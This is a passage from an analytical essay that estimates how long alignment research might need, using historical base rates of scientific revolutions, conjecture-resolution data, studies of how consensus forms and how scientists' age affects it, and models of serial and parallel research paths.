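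| Definitions of security | 2 | 0 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Special relativity | 18 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Quantum mechanics | 0 | 26 | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| Information theory | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 | 31 |
| Common descent | up to 7 | 22 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Mendelian inheritance | up to 6 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 69 |
| Germ theory | 0 | 36 | 14 | 50 | 50 |
| Bayesian revival | 3 | 36 | 10 | 50 | 237 |
| Continental drift | up to 10 | 51 | 7 | 60–70 | about 300 |
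| Critique of significance testing | 0 | 0 | over 66 | over 66 | over 66 |
| Neural networks | 15 | 28 | 29 | 72 | 72 |
| Causal inference | up to 3 | 50 | 26–41 | 80–95 | 80–95 |
| Reality of atoms | 5 | 55 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| Natural selection | up to 8 | 92 | 15 | 110 | 110 |
| Moving Earth | 50 | 30 | 160 | 240 | about 670 |
| **Median** | 5 or less | 9 | 10 | 40 | 66–69 |

The medians of the three stages add up to much less than 40 years because most revolutions had one long delay, and it came at different stages. The longest stage was turning an idea into a usable theory in ten cases, winning acceptance in six, and finding the idea in five.

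The median falls to 24 years if we measure the time to a usable theory instead of a working consensus. Nine of the 21 cases had a usable theory within ten years, while only two reached a working consensus that fast. But the nine include Mendel's pea experiments and the critique of significance testing, and hardly anyone acted on either for decades.

Choosing earlier start dates, such as Kirchhoff for quantum mechanics or Leibniz for computability, raises the median to nearly 70 years, even though it changes only eight cases. Starting later, when the idea was first proposed, makes little difference and gives a median of 38 years. Popular accounts can give much longer durations. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, begins the Copernican story in 500 CE and ends it with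 Galileo's telescope. That period spans eleven centuries but leaves out the decades after Galileo when working astronomers were still arguing.

The base rate depends even more on the reference class, the set of past cases we choose as comparable, than on the dates. In five of the cases (computability, information theory, NP-completeness, public-key cryptography and definitions of security), the central step was a definition or proof that a few trained readers could check. The median for these five is 12 years, and the median for the other sixteen is 50. There are also only 21 cases. They aren't a random sample of conceptual revolutions, but even if they were, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between about 16 and 66 years.

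### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers more cases and clearer dates. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled each one, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On that curve, half of a set of open conjectures is settled after 117 years.

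It is hard to estimate how long conjectures take to resolve because many are still open. Nobody knows how long those will take, but leaving them out would make mathematicians look faster than they are. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles this by counting each open conjecture as unresolved for the time it has been open so far.

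Suppose mathematicians solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 30 and 50 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years. At age 10, four of the five are still open. The 20-year-old conjecture then leaves the count, because nobody has seen what happens to it later. At age 30, two of the remaining three are still open, and at age 50, one of the remaining two. Multiplying the fractions gives 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, so we estimate that about 27 percent of conjectures are still open after 50 years. The estimated median wait is 50 years, compared with 30 for the solved conjectures alone.

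With the fitted half-life, the share still unsolved after t years is

S(t) = 2^(−t/117).

A conjecture has about a 3 percent chance of being solved within 5 years, 6 percent within 10, and 26 percent within 50.

An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for a century has the same chance of being resolved in the next decade as one posed last week. That's hard to believe of a conceptual revolution, since physicists were surely closer to quantum mechanics in 1924 than in 1901.

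Hisano and Sornette (2012, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*) also started from Wikipedia but estimated a shorter wait. Using 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open, they could not reject the hypothesis of a constant 1 percent chance of a proof each year. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69, with about a 5 percent chance of a proof within 5 years and 10 percent within 10.

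They had little confidence in the figure. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly in step with world population, so most conjectures are young and few have existed long enough to have taken a long time to resolve. They also thought the list misses many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve, because a conjecture usually becomes famous only after people have tried and failed to resolve it for a while.

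A 2010 estimate in *New Scientist*, based on 18 solved problems and no open ones, gave even odds that mathematicians would settle P versus NP by 2024. This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hisano and Sornette responded with an estimate of 41 percent, which still looks too high. It matches a rate of 1 percent a year counted from 1971, but the problem was still open in 2012, and counting from then the same rate gives only 11 percent. Mathematicians had not settled the question by the end of 2024.

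The conjectures' fame could bias these half-lives in either direction. Bergal notes that especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the estimated half-life too long, and that people may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, which would make it too short.

The problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős give a rough check on the 117-year half-life, because enthusiasts have catalogued them whether or not they are famous. Jason Willems' *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 of 1,221 as resolved, some recently with AI's help. If a typical problem on the list is about 50 years old, which is a guess, the half-life is about 55 years. Erdős also offered cash for hundreds of problems, presumably ones he thought harder or more important, and Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017) reports that mathematicians had claimed only a handful of the prizes in twenty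 years. So 117 years is probably too long for mathematical problems in general, but may be about right for the famous ones, at least before AI solved several of those in 2026.

Most conjectures are stated in existing concepts, so settling one is not a conceptual revolution. The time for a conjecture is also counted only until its proof, so the fairest comparison is with the 24 years that the median revolution took to reach a usable theory. Conjectures look so much slower partly because their figures include the failures.

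### Consensus in citation networks

The consensus dates in the pooled table depend on historians' judgement. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They mapped which papers on a question cite which others, and looked for clusters of papers that mostly cite each other. Their measure, modularity, is the share of citations that stay inside a cluster minus the share expected by chance. Modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for two equal camps that never cite each other, and about zero for papers that cite at random. They adjusted it for the size of the literature and took a lasting fall to a low level as a sign of consensus.

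A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, mentions six settled cases, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. It also mentions two that were disputed at the time, one on mobile phones and one on vaccines and autism. Three patterns emerged, which Shwed and Bearman (2012) call spiral, cyclical and flat in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*. In a spiral, researchers settle the main question quickly and move on to narrower ones. Climate research followed this pattern, and The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* dates agreement that humans are causing climate change to the early 1990s.

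The Conversation dates the first evidence on smoking to the late 1950s and describes a debate that rose and fell for decades. It blames this on tobacco companies that paid for biased research. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came in 1964, before the citation network had settled. Disagreement grew again in the 1970s, and the project report, drawing on interviews, traces this to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. By contrast, there was almost no dispute about coffee.

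adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, applied the method to 19,430 papers. They found rival camps until the mid-1980s, a sharp fall in modularity over the next ten years and a low level ever since. The most cited recent papers agreed that children of same-sex couples fare no differently from others. However, when adams and Light kept only the papers closest to the question, consensus appeared to come later.

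Critics objected that Shwed and Bearman count hostile and friendly citations alike. The pair answered that telling them apart would need expert judgement, which they had set out to avoid. A more serious problem is that clusters can form without any dispute. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals rose between 1988 and 2008, interrupted by a sudden drop after the journals began labelling articles by discipline. Researchers in a growing field may simply specialise and read less of each other's work.

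None of these questions required new basic concepts, so the results apply only to the third stage. A question of plain fact can apparently take anything from no time to several decades to settle. In a revolution, scientists have to accept more than a fact, so revolutions probably take longer than these cases did. The exception is smoking, where the tobacco companies' money prolonged the argument.

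### Neglected papers and rejected scientists

Some papers win recognition only after decades of neglect, as Mendel's did. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for others among 22 million papers. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year in between, they subtract the actual count from the line's value and divide the result by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. They then add up the results. A paper with no citations until 50 years after publication, when it gets 100, scores 2,450. If the 100 citations come after 10 years instead, it scores 450. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores zero.

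The scores varied continuously from normal papers to long-neglected ones, which suggests that long neglect is an extreme case of something common. The fifteen papers with the highest scores were rarely cited for 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. In one of them, from 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Its citations took off in 1994. Another, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, began to be cited heavily in 2007, soon after physicists had learned to isolate graphene. The paper on the Los Alamos method for sampling probabilities, which statisticians ignored until 1990, also has a high score.

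Ke and colleagues' score favors papers that went a long time with few citations, so it selects extreme cases, and 67 years should not be treated as a typical delay. About 80 percent of the top thousand papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. Many of them probably had few citations until someone found a use for them, and their own fields may never have disputed them.

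Such lists leave out papers that never wake up, which makes rescue look more likely than it is. Anthony van Raan, who introduced the term "sleeping beauty", found in earlier work, summarised in his *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), that the longer a deeply neglected paper has slept, the less likely it is to wake. Conjectures on an exponential curve, by contrast, have constant chances. The delays may be getting shorter, at least for applied work. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites evidence from physics, chemistry and engineering that patents had begun to cite sleeping papers sooner.

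Scott Alexander was more optimistic in Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), which checked the first ten entries on a viral list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them. He thought the story was basically right for two of them. Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space went ignored for thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for saying a gigantic flood had shaped eastern Washington. Alexander considered the story half right for two more. Most of the others had supporters from the start or won people over within a few years, as Robert Bakker did with warm-blooded dinosaurs. Alexander guessed that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

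Ten years is also the median for the third stage in the pooled table, though Alexander was giving an impression, not a calculation. Whoever compiled the list wanted examples of stubborn resistance, which should bias the average upward, but including only people who turned out to be right and got credit for it biases it downward.

Alexander also mentions the discovery that many published findings don't replicate. He says scientists took about ten years to accept that this was a serious problem, counting from a 2005 paper by John Ioannidis. Changing their habits is taking far longer, judging by the unfinished critique of significance testing.

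### Which way the errors run

Historians study revolutions that mattered, and large changes probably took longer than small ones. Ashouri and colleagues describe paradigm-shifting discoveries as "a tail phenomenon", meaning they lie at the extreme end of the range. Using famous cases therefore pushes the median above the time a typical change of concepts takes. Forgetting pushes it up too, because if a field changes its concepts in three years and nobody objects, people are unlikely to remember the change as a revolution, and it won't appear in a table like the one above. Neither bias matters much if alignment needs a change as large as relativity, because then the famous cases are the right comparison.

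Counting unfinished and failed revolutions would instead raise the median. Only one of the 21 cases is unfinished, though there must be many more. Physicists have argued for about a century over what happens in a quantum measurement, for example. If we added ten unfinished efforts, each already 60 years old, the median would rise from 40 years to at least 60.

This bias also makes science seem to have sped up. All four cases that began in 1965 or later took less than twenty years, but a revolution that began in 1979 and takes seventy years will not finish until 2049, so nobody can list it yet. Some anomalies also never lead to a revolution. The discrepancy in the Moon's orbit, for example, turned out to come from an error in the calculation, not in Newton's theory.

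Choosing start dates in hindsight can make the median too long or too short. Historians who know the outcome tend to find early precursors, which makes a revolution look longer. Counting from when the problem was recognised removes much of this bias. But historians also know which question turned out to be the right one, and can start counting from when someone had already stated it clearly. This makes mathematical cases such as computability look too fast.

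Leaving out unfinished cases probably causes the largest of these errors, since the conjecture data include them and give much longer waits. Forty years is therefore more likely to be too short than too long for a revolution as large as the famous ones, though it is probably too long for a smaller change that a few people can check by proof.

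## What takes up the time?

The 40-year median applies to alignment only if whatever delayed the earlier fields would also delay alignment. Geologists could not settle the argument over continental drift until they had magnetic surveys of the ocean floor. That delay is relevant to alignment only if alignment researchers also need data that nobody can yet collect.

Five causes account for most of the delays in the 21 cases, and each has a fairly clear example:

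- Waiting for instruments or data: geologists lacked both for most of the continental drift debate.
- Missing mathematics: from 1900 biologists had Mendel's factors, but until 1930 they had no full mathematical theory of how selection acts on many factors at once.
- A missing concept: physicists had the experiments and most of the equations of special relativity before 1905, but not Einstein's concept of time.
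- Resistance by established researchers: most users of significance tests have carried on as before, 66 years after Rozeboom's critique.
- Training a new generation: several of the physicists who completed quantum mechanics were in their early twenties and had learned their trade on the failures of the older quantum theory.

Resistance is easy to confuse with waiting for data, since in both cases most researchers reject an idea that later turns out to be right. Looking at how researchers responded once the data arrived helps tell the two apart. Arthur Holmes admitted in 1928 that he had no data to support his idea of currents in the mantle, according to Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born*. The data came in the 1960s, and James Trefil writes in APS News that geologists then gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years.

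The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part, recalls in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that most of his colleagues adopted plate tectonics before it had been demonstrated. They set aside a few major observations that seemed to contradict it, to deal with later, so they were probably not very stubborn to begin with. Geologists had little new to discuss for much of what Frankel, in *The Continental Drift Controversy*, calls a sixty-year debate. Resistance may still have lengthened the wait, because those who had dismissed drift had no reason to look for evidence of it.

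Scientists can also neglect an idea without opposing it. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) argues that scientists take up a new idea if it contributes to a discussion they are already having, and often ignore it if they find it hard to interpret. They seem to have neglected Mendel's paper for these reasons more than out of hostility.

### Planck's principle

A popular explanation combines resistance with the training of a new generation. Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to it. Sociologists call this Planck's principle, and others sum it up as "science advances one funeral at a time." If it is true, better evidence and arguments can do little to speed up the third stage, because its length depends on how long scientists live.

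Darwin expected something similar. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) quotes the passage of the *Origin* in which Darwin gave up on convincing experienced naturalists and put his hopes in "young and rising" ones.

He was too pessimistic. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) compared the ages of British scientists in 1859 with the dates they accepted evolution. Those still holding out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. But the great majority had accepted it by then, and among them age had no relation to how soon they did so. Another study, described in the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, followed the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade and found no influence of age.

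In the case of plate tectonics, older scientists were quicker to change their minds at first. Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to work out when each began to treat the continents as mobile. The few who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who changed their minds in 1964, the gap was 23 years. The gap began to narrow in 1966, when opinion in the field turned, and it later reversed.

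Messeri's explanation is that supporting a disputed theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory becomes respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists switch faster because they have less invested in the old view. The history of oxygen also fits this explanation. Lavoisier's first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists did not convert more readily than older ones until after 1785.

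Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. He was thinking of his early work on heat, which won acceptance in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped settle the argument in Planck's favor, was fourteen years older.

These studies are limited because they cover only theories that won. If older scientists had killed off a good theory completely, nobody would have studied its reception. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) uses a computer simulation to show how age could matter. The simulated scientists become surer of their opinions over time, while newcomers start with moderate ones, so replacing older scientists with newcomers helps a better theory spread. But this replacement helps only if the scientists who do experiments trust their own results enough. The simulation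 shows that Planck's principle could work, but the cases of Darwin and plate tectonics suggest that it usually hasn't determined how quickly scientists accept a new theory.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further and holds that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. He points out that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years of Lavoisier putting it into proper shape, and that Joseph Priestley, who never accepted it, was an exception. This is roughly right for most of the 21 cases, but Mercier counts only the time after the arguments are already good. If he is right, most of the time goes into making the arguments good, and in ten of the cases the longest stage was the one from idea to usable theory.

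### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The best evidence in Planck's favour concerns much smaller changes. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015; final version 2019) began with 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

Azoulay and his co-authors studied what happened to the topics these scientists had worked on. They took the papers each scientist's laboratory published in the five years before the scientist died, and used a search tool to find papers on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts. The tool ignores who cites whom and who works with whom, so it doesn't favour papers by the dead scientist's friends. This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields.

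Research topics also grow and shrink for other reasons, so they needed to estimate what would have happened without the death. They matched each dead scientist's paper with others from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by leading scientists of about the same age who were still alive. They built subfields around those papers in the same way and compared how the two groups changed. Suppose people who had never worked with either scientist published 10 papers a year in each subfield before the death. If they then published 8 a year in the living scientist's subfield and 8.7 in the dead scientist's, the estimated effect of the death would be a rise of about 9 percent, even though output fell in both.

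The actual rise in newcomers' papers was 8.6 percent. Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, and the newcomers' extra papers fully made up for that loss five years after the death. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work, and they drew on more recent research.

Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and were not the dead scientist's old rivals. The stars probably hadn't kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three had edited journals. The effect was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent scientists. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were put off by the prospect of challenging such a person.

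These findings don't show that deaths bring about conceptual revolutions, because the subfields all belonged to a part of biology whose basic concepts had been settled for decades. Azoulay and colleagues describe the changes as revolutions with a "small r". They also say that the evidence gives little support to Planck's principle for real paradigm shifts, perhaps because scientists would lose too much by ignoring them. They warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics.

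The study also provides less evidence about age than its title suggests. Each death removed a powerful person, who in most cases was also fairly old, and the people who moved into the field were not necessarily young. The 8.6 percent rise in outsiders' papers is also far too small to explain delays of several decades.

### Do older scientists hold back new ideas?

In a much larger study, which appeared in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). As their careers went on, these scientists produced more papers that linked previously unconnected work and fewer that displaced earlier work. The average age of the papers they cited rose by about a month for every year of their careers. Pittwire (2026), the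 University of Pittsburgh's news service, adds that older scientists push younger ones towards older references, in their laboratories and when they review papers for journals.

The finding about displacing earlier work depends on a measure called the disruption index. A paper's score is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite either. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 with just three later papers, if two cite it without its references and one cites both. They also identified the countries that the original charts left unlabelled. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. The differences may just reflect what scientists in small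 or poorly funded research systems cite.

Cui and his co-authors also argued that the end of compulsory retirement at American universities in 1994 made American science more backward-looking. Larrègue and Gingras reply that references in American papers aged by only about 0.3 years relative to British ones, and that the difference was statistically significant in only two of the years studied. Their criticism seems sound. It also applies to Azoulay and colleagues' argument that the newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt their subfields, which relied on a similar index, but not to Azoulay and colleagues' count of papers, which doesn't depend on the index.

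Studies of the words in papers avoid this problem. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* found that biomedical researchers close to an innovator in their network took up new ideas most when the innovator was young, while more distant researchers took them up most when the innovator was mid-career. So a field that lost its older members might try more new ideas but could also be worse at spreading them.

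### Do new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature?

Some people in the alignment debate apply the generational explanation to whole fields. In their account, the founders of a new field have such compelling ideas that the young people who join them spend years filling in details. Serious criticism comes only after 20 or 30 years, from a generation that grew up in the field but owes less to its founders. The field then needs more time to combine the ideas that survive, so it takes 30 to 40 years to mature, and they say nobody has ever sped this up. If alignment research is about fifteen years old, it would have another 15 to 25 years to go. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who thinks much of the work has to happen in sequence, suggests that the right intuitions may come only to people who grew up with the failures of earlier attempts.

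Quantum mechanics is the best example for this view. Werner Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac were born between 1900 and 1902, around the time Planck proposed his idea. They knew where the older theory failed and had no part in creating it. But Max Born was 42 when he worked on the theory with Heisenberg, and Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his own version.

An average of 30 to 40 years is reasonable and close to the 40-year median for the revolutions. But if the growth of a new generation determined how long they took, most of the 21 cases should have taken about that long. Only four did, while eight were faster and nine were slower. The comparison is imperfect because a revolution is not the same as a field growing up, though the argument about alignment relies on much the same history.

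Critics also don't have to start out in the field they criticize. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali identified what was missing from public-key cryptography six years after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed it. Judea Pearl came to causal inference from computer science. The newcomers who revived the life scientists' subfields came mostly from other subfields, and the first North Americans to accept that continents move were well into their careers. Fields that are open to outsiders can probably get serious criticism much sooner than the generational argument implies.

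*Science advances one funeral at a time*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, takes its title from Planck's saying but is mainly about careers. It lists scientists whose colleagues rejected them, including Alfred Wegener, Barry Marshall and the geneticist Barbara McClintock, and warns that alignment researchers also drift towards safe, established topics for the sake of their careers. A commenter correctly objected that McClintock and Marshall persuaded many of their contemporaries, which makes the title misleading. The worry about careers doesn't depend on the title being right, though. In a poll mentioned in the post, most of the alignment researchers who answered did not expect the established approaches to solve the core problems in time. If they are right, the field could lose years because career incentives keep researchers working on those approaches.

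Acceptance has not clearly become faster. Clerestory contrasts the slow acceptance of Copernicus and Newton with that of quantum theory, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought needed only eleven years. But those eleven years end in 1911, well before physicists had a theory that worked for most atoms. Statisticians have since taken far longer to accept causal inference.

### Which delays could faster thinking remove?

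Missing mathematics is the easiest cause of delay to remove, because working it out requires no ships, patients or laboratory animals. Udny Yule was trying to reconcile Mendel's factors with smooth variation in 1902. Ronald Fisher succeeded in 1918, but a much faster mathematician with the same information might have needed only weeks.

Faster thinking could also help with a missing concept, although it is harder to say how much. Special relativity probably needed no experimental result later than 1887, so somebody could have thought of it up to 18 years before Einstein did. But physicists as able as Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré spent years on the problem and kept the ether in their theories, and they might have done so even if they had thought ten times faster.

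Training would take less time too if the new researchers were machines that could absorb a field's history quickly, but somebody would still have to make the mistakes they learn from.

Better thinking can't shorten the wait for an experiment's data. In the antibiotic trials, it would not have made the ulcers return sooner. But it can reduce the number of experiments and get people to do the right one earlier. Alignment researchers can run many experiments on a computer in hours, which gives them a great advantage over geologists. But they also want to know how systems more capable than today's will behave, and they can't observe those until somebody builds them.

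Faster thinking probably helps least with resistance that comes from habit and incentives. Psychologists already had good enough arguments for giving up significance tests, but they still needed journals and employers to stop rewarding significant results, which was up to editors and universities.

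## Do more researchers shorten it?

Adding researchers is another way to get a missing concept sooner, and the easiest one to fund. How much time it saves depends on how far they can divide the work, and on whether they speed one another up or just make separate attempts.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that extra people can't replace serial time, the calendar time needed when each step depends on the result of the one before. In his simple model, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of those years among themselves in five-year chunks. The other 100 form four strands that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

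Forty people could finish this project in 25 years, with four on the long strands and 36 on everything else. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. Soares used the model to criticise researchers who speed up AI development but say they advance alignment even more. If powerful AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the long strands won't be finished in time, even if their work also completes the other 900 person-years.

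The numbers are only illustrative. Soares counts most study of how existing AI systems behave as work that people can share, and the search for the right concepts as long serial work. He considers 25 years optimistic, because a field may need several generations to get its concepts right. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, a branch of mathematics. General relativity is weak evidence for a stretch that long, since it took Einstein only eight years.

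Some critics pointed out that engineering speeds up in wartime, when governments put many more people on a problem. A defender of the model answered that extra people help once they know roughly what they are trying to build, and that alignment researchers don't. A better objection is that nobody can tell in advance which work belongs in the long strands. Many ships' crews could share the surveying of the ocean floor, for example, and their surveys supplied the evidence that continental drift had lacked for decades.

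### Do alignment researchers speed one another up?

Soares also claimed that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each strong newcomer starts a separate line of research instead. He named five leading researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, whose programmes contribute little to one another. He thought assistants and good support might make one such researcher twice as fast. He also said he had tried several ways to get these researchers to combine their efforts, without success.

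Part of the reason may be cultural. One reader replied that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment researchers often prefer to reinvent an idea in their own terms. Another argued that newcomers save time by reading about other people's failures, even if they then take a different approach.

In *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online discussion of Soares's argument, a commenter with academic experience guessed that two competent researchers already interested in a new problem have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on it. Ten researchers form only 45 pairs, so even at the higher odds there is a one in five chance of at least one good match. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include between 5 and 25 good matches. The field Soares was looking at may therefore have been too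 small for researchers to make each other more productive, though people in a larger field would still have to find their partners.

### How long does the fastest of many paths take?

Soares described his worry with another simple model, in which every leading researcher's approach would take exactly 30 years to succeed, so starting more approaches saves no time. Many readers replied that some approaches are surely faster than others, and that if nobody knows which is fastest, it makes sense to try many.

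One suggestion is that with n independent approaches, the average wait would fall from 30 years to 30/n years. This is correct if each approach is as likely to succeed in its first week as in any later week. But a thousand approaches would then produce a new theory in eleven days on average, which is hard to believe.

A lognormal distribution is more plausible. It means that the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve, so very short durations are rare. Suppose the median is 30 years and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. About two thirds of paths then take between 18 and 49 years. If F(t) is the chance that one path has succeeded by year t, the chance that none of N independent paths has succeeded is (1 − F(t))^N. The median time for the fastest path is the t at which this equals one half, so

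F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/N).

For ten paths, F(t) is 6.7 percent. On a bell curve, 6.7 percent of cases lie more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so t = 30 × e^(−1.5 × 0.5), or about 14 years. For a hundred paths, the cutoff is 2.46 standard deviations below the mean and t is about 9 years. For a thousand, the cutoff is 3.20 and t is about 6 years.

The table compares this with three less favourable cases. In the first, the paths differ less in length. In the second, the paths share some obstacles, so the logarithms of their durations have a correlation of 0.5. In the third, every path needs at least ten years of serial work, and only the time beyond that varies.

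| Number of paths | Independent | Less variation (0.25) | Correlated | Ten-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| 100 | 9 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 14 |

Going from one path to ten saves the most time in every column, and going from a hundred to a thousand saves only two or three years. The standard deviation of 0.5 is a guess. It is about 0.9 for the 21 revolutions, but those addressed different problems, and attempts at the same problem probably vary less.

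Past discoveries suggest that paths are often correlated. If ten paths were independent, the second would succeed about four years after the first, on average. But Church and Turing published their definitions of what can be computed in the same year, Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's versions of quantum mechanics came less than a year apart, and three people rediscovered Mendel's ratios in a single year. People in the same field tend to need the same missing pieces, so they find the answer at about the same time. One exception is natural selection, which Darwin thought of twenty years before Wallace.

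The calculation also assumes that everyone recognises the right answer. If the field notices only one success in ten, a thousand paths are as useful as about a hundred, and the wait rises from six years to nine. Mistaking a wrong answer for the right one is worse. Suppose 50 paths each take a median of 30 years to reach a correct theory, and another 50 each take a median of 15 to reach a convincing but wrong one. The first wrong theory will typically appear after about five years and the first correct one after about ten. Adding paths makes both appear sooner, but the wrong one still tends to come first. Accepting a wrong theory is a particular risk in alignment, because the decisive tests may not be possible until more capable systems exist.

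These savings don't apply in full to the historical base rate, because the median of 24 years to a usable theory already describes the path that succeeded first, out of however many people tried at the time. If past fields typically had the equivalent of ten independent paths and alignment had a hundred, the 24 years would fall to about 15. With a thousand paths, it would fall to about 10.

It is unclear how many such paths alignment has. *PSA*, by two people who work on AI safety, says that little work unarguably tries to find out how to align superintelligent AI, because most of the safety field aims at that goal indirectly. AI systems working as researchers could add many paths, though copies of one model would probably think alike.

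### Paying for several attempts at once

Economists studied a similar question during the Cold War, when the American military had to decide how many versions of a new weapon to develop. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design then needs another 20 months, and a poor one another 50. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good.

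With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls slightly, from $90 million to $88 million, because the air force is less likely to finish a poor design. But no number of prototypes can bring the time below 40 months, because even a good design needs two periods of 20 months. Nelson's example therefore has a minimum serial time, like Soares's model.

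The air force could also build prototypes one after another and stop when it finds a good design. With a limit of three, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Scherer concludes that it makes sense to try more approaches at once when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment, if the people who worry about it are right about the stakes.

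The Manhattan Project, the best-known example, began with five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four of them into production. Which methods looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but less than a year later the project had cancelled its centrifuge plant. Choosing a single method early would have been a serious gamble. However, the project's scientists could measure whether a method had worked, and they already had the physics they needed, so they were no longer looking for basic concepts.

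Trying every approach in parallel is less useful for a problem like alignment if each failure teaches researchers something. Scherer (1966) notes in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that researchers can use what they learn only if they leave some approaches for later. For example, a hundred physicists starting from scratch in 1900 might not have found quantum mechanics much sooner, because they would have had no failed theories to learn from.

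Scherer also observed that approaches within a single organisation tend to stay close to the ideas its leaders favour. An organisation that funds ten approaches may therefore get the benefit of only two or three. This is an argument for letting alignment researchers pursue separate directions, and it makes their failure to combine their efforts look less worrying than Soares thought.

### What happens in large fields

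The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling in other industries.

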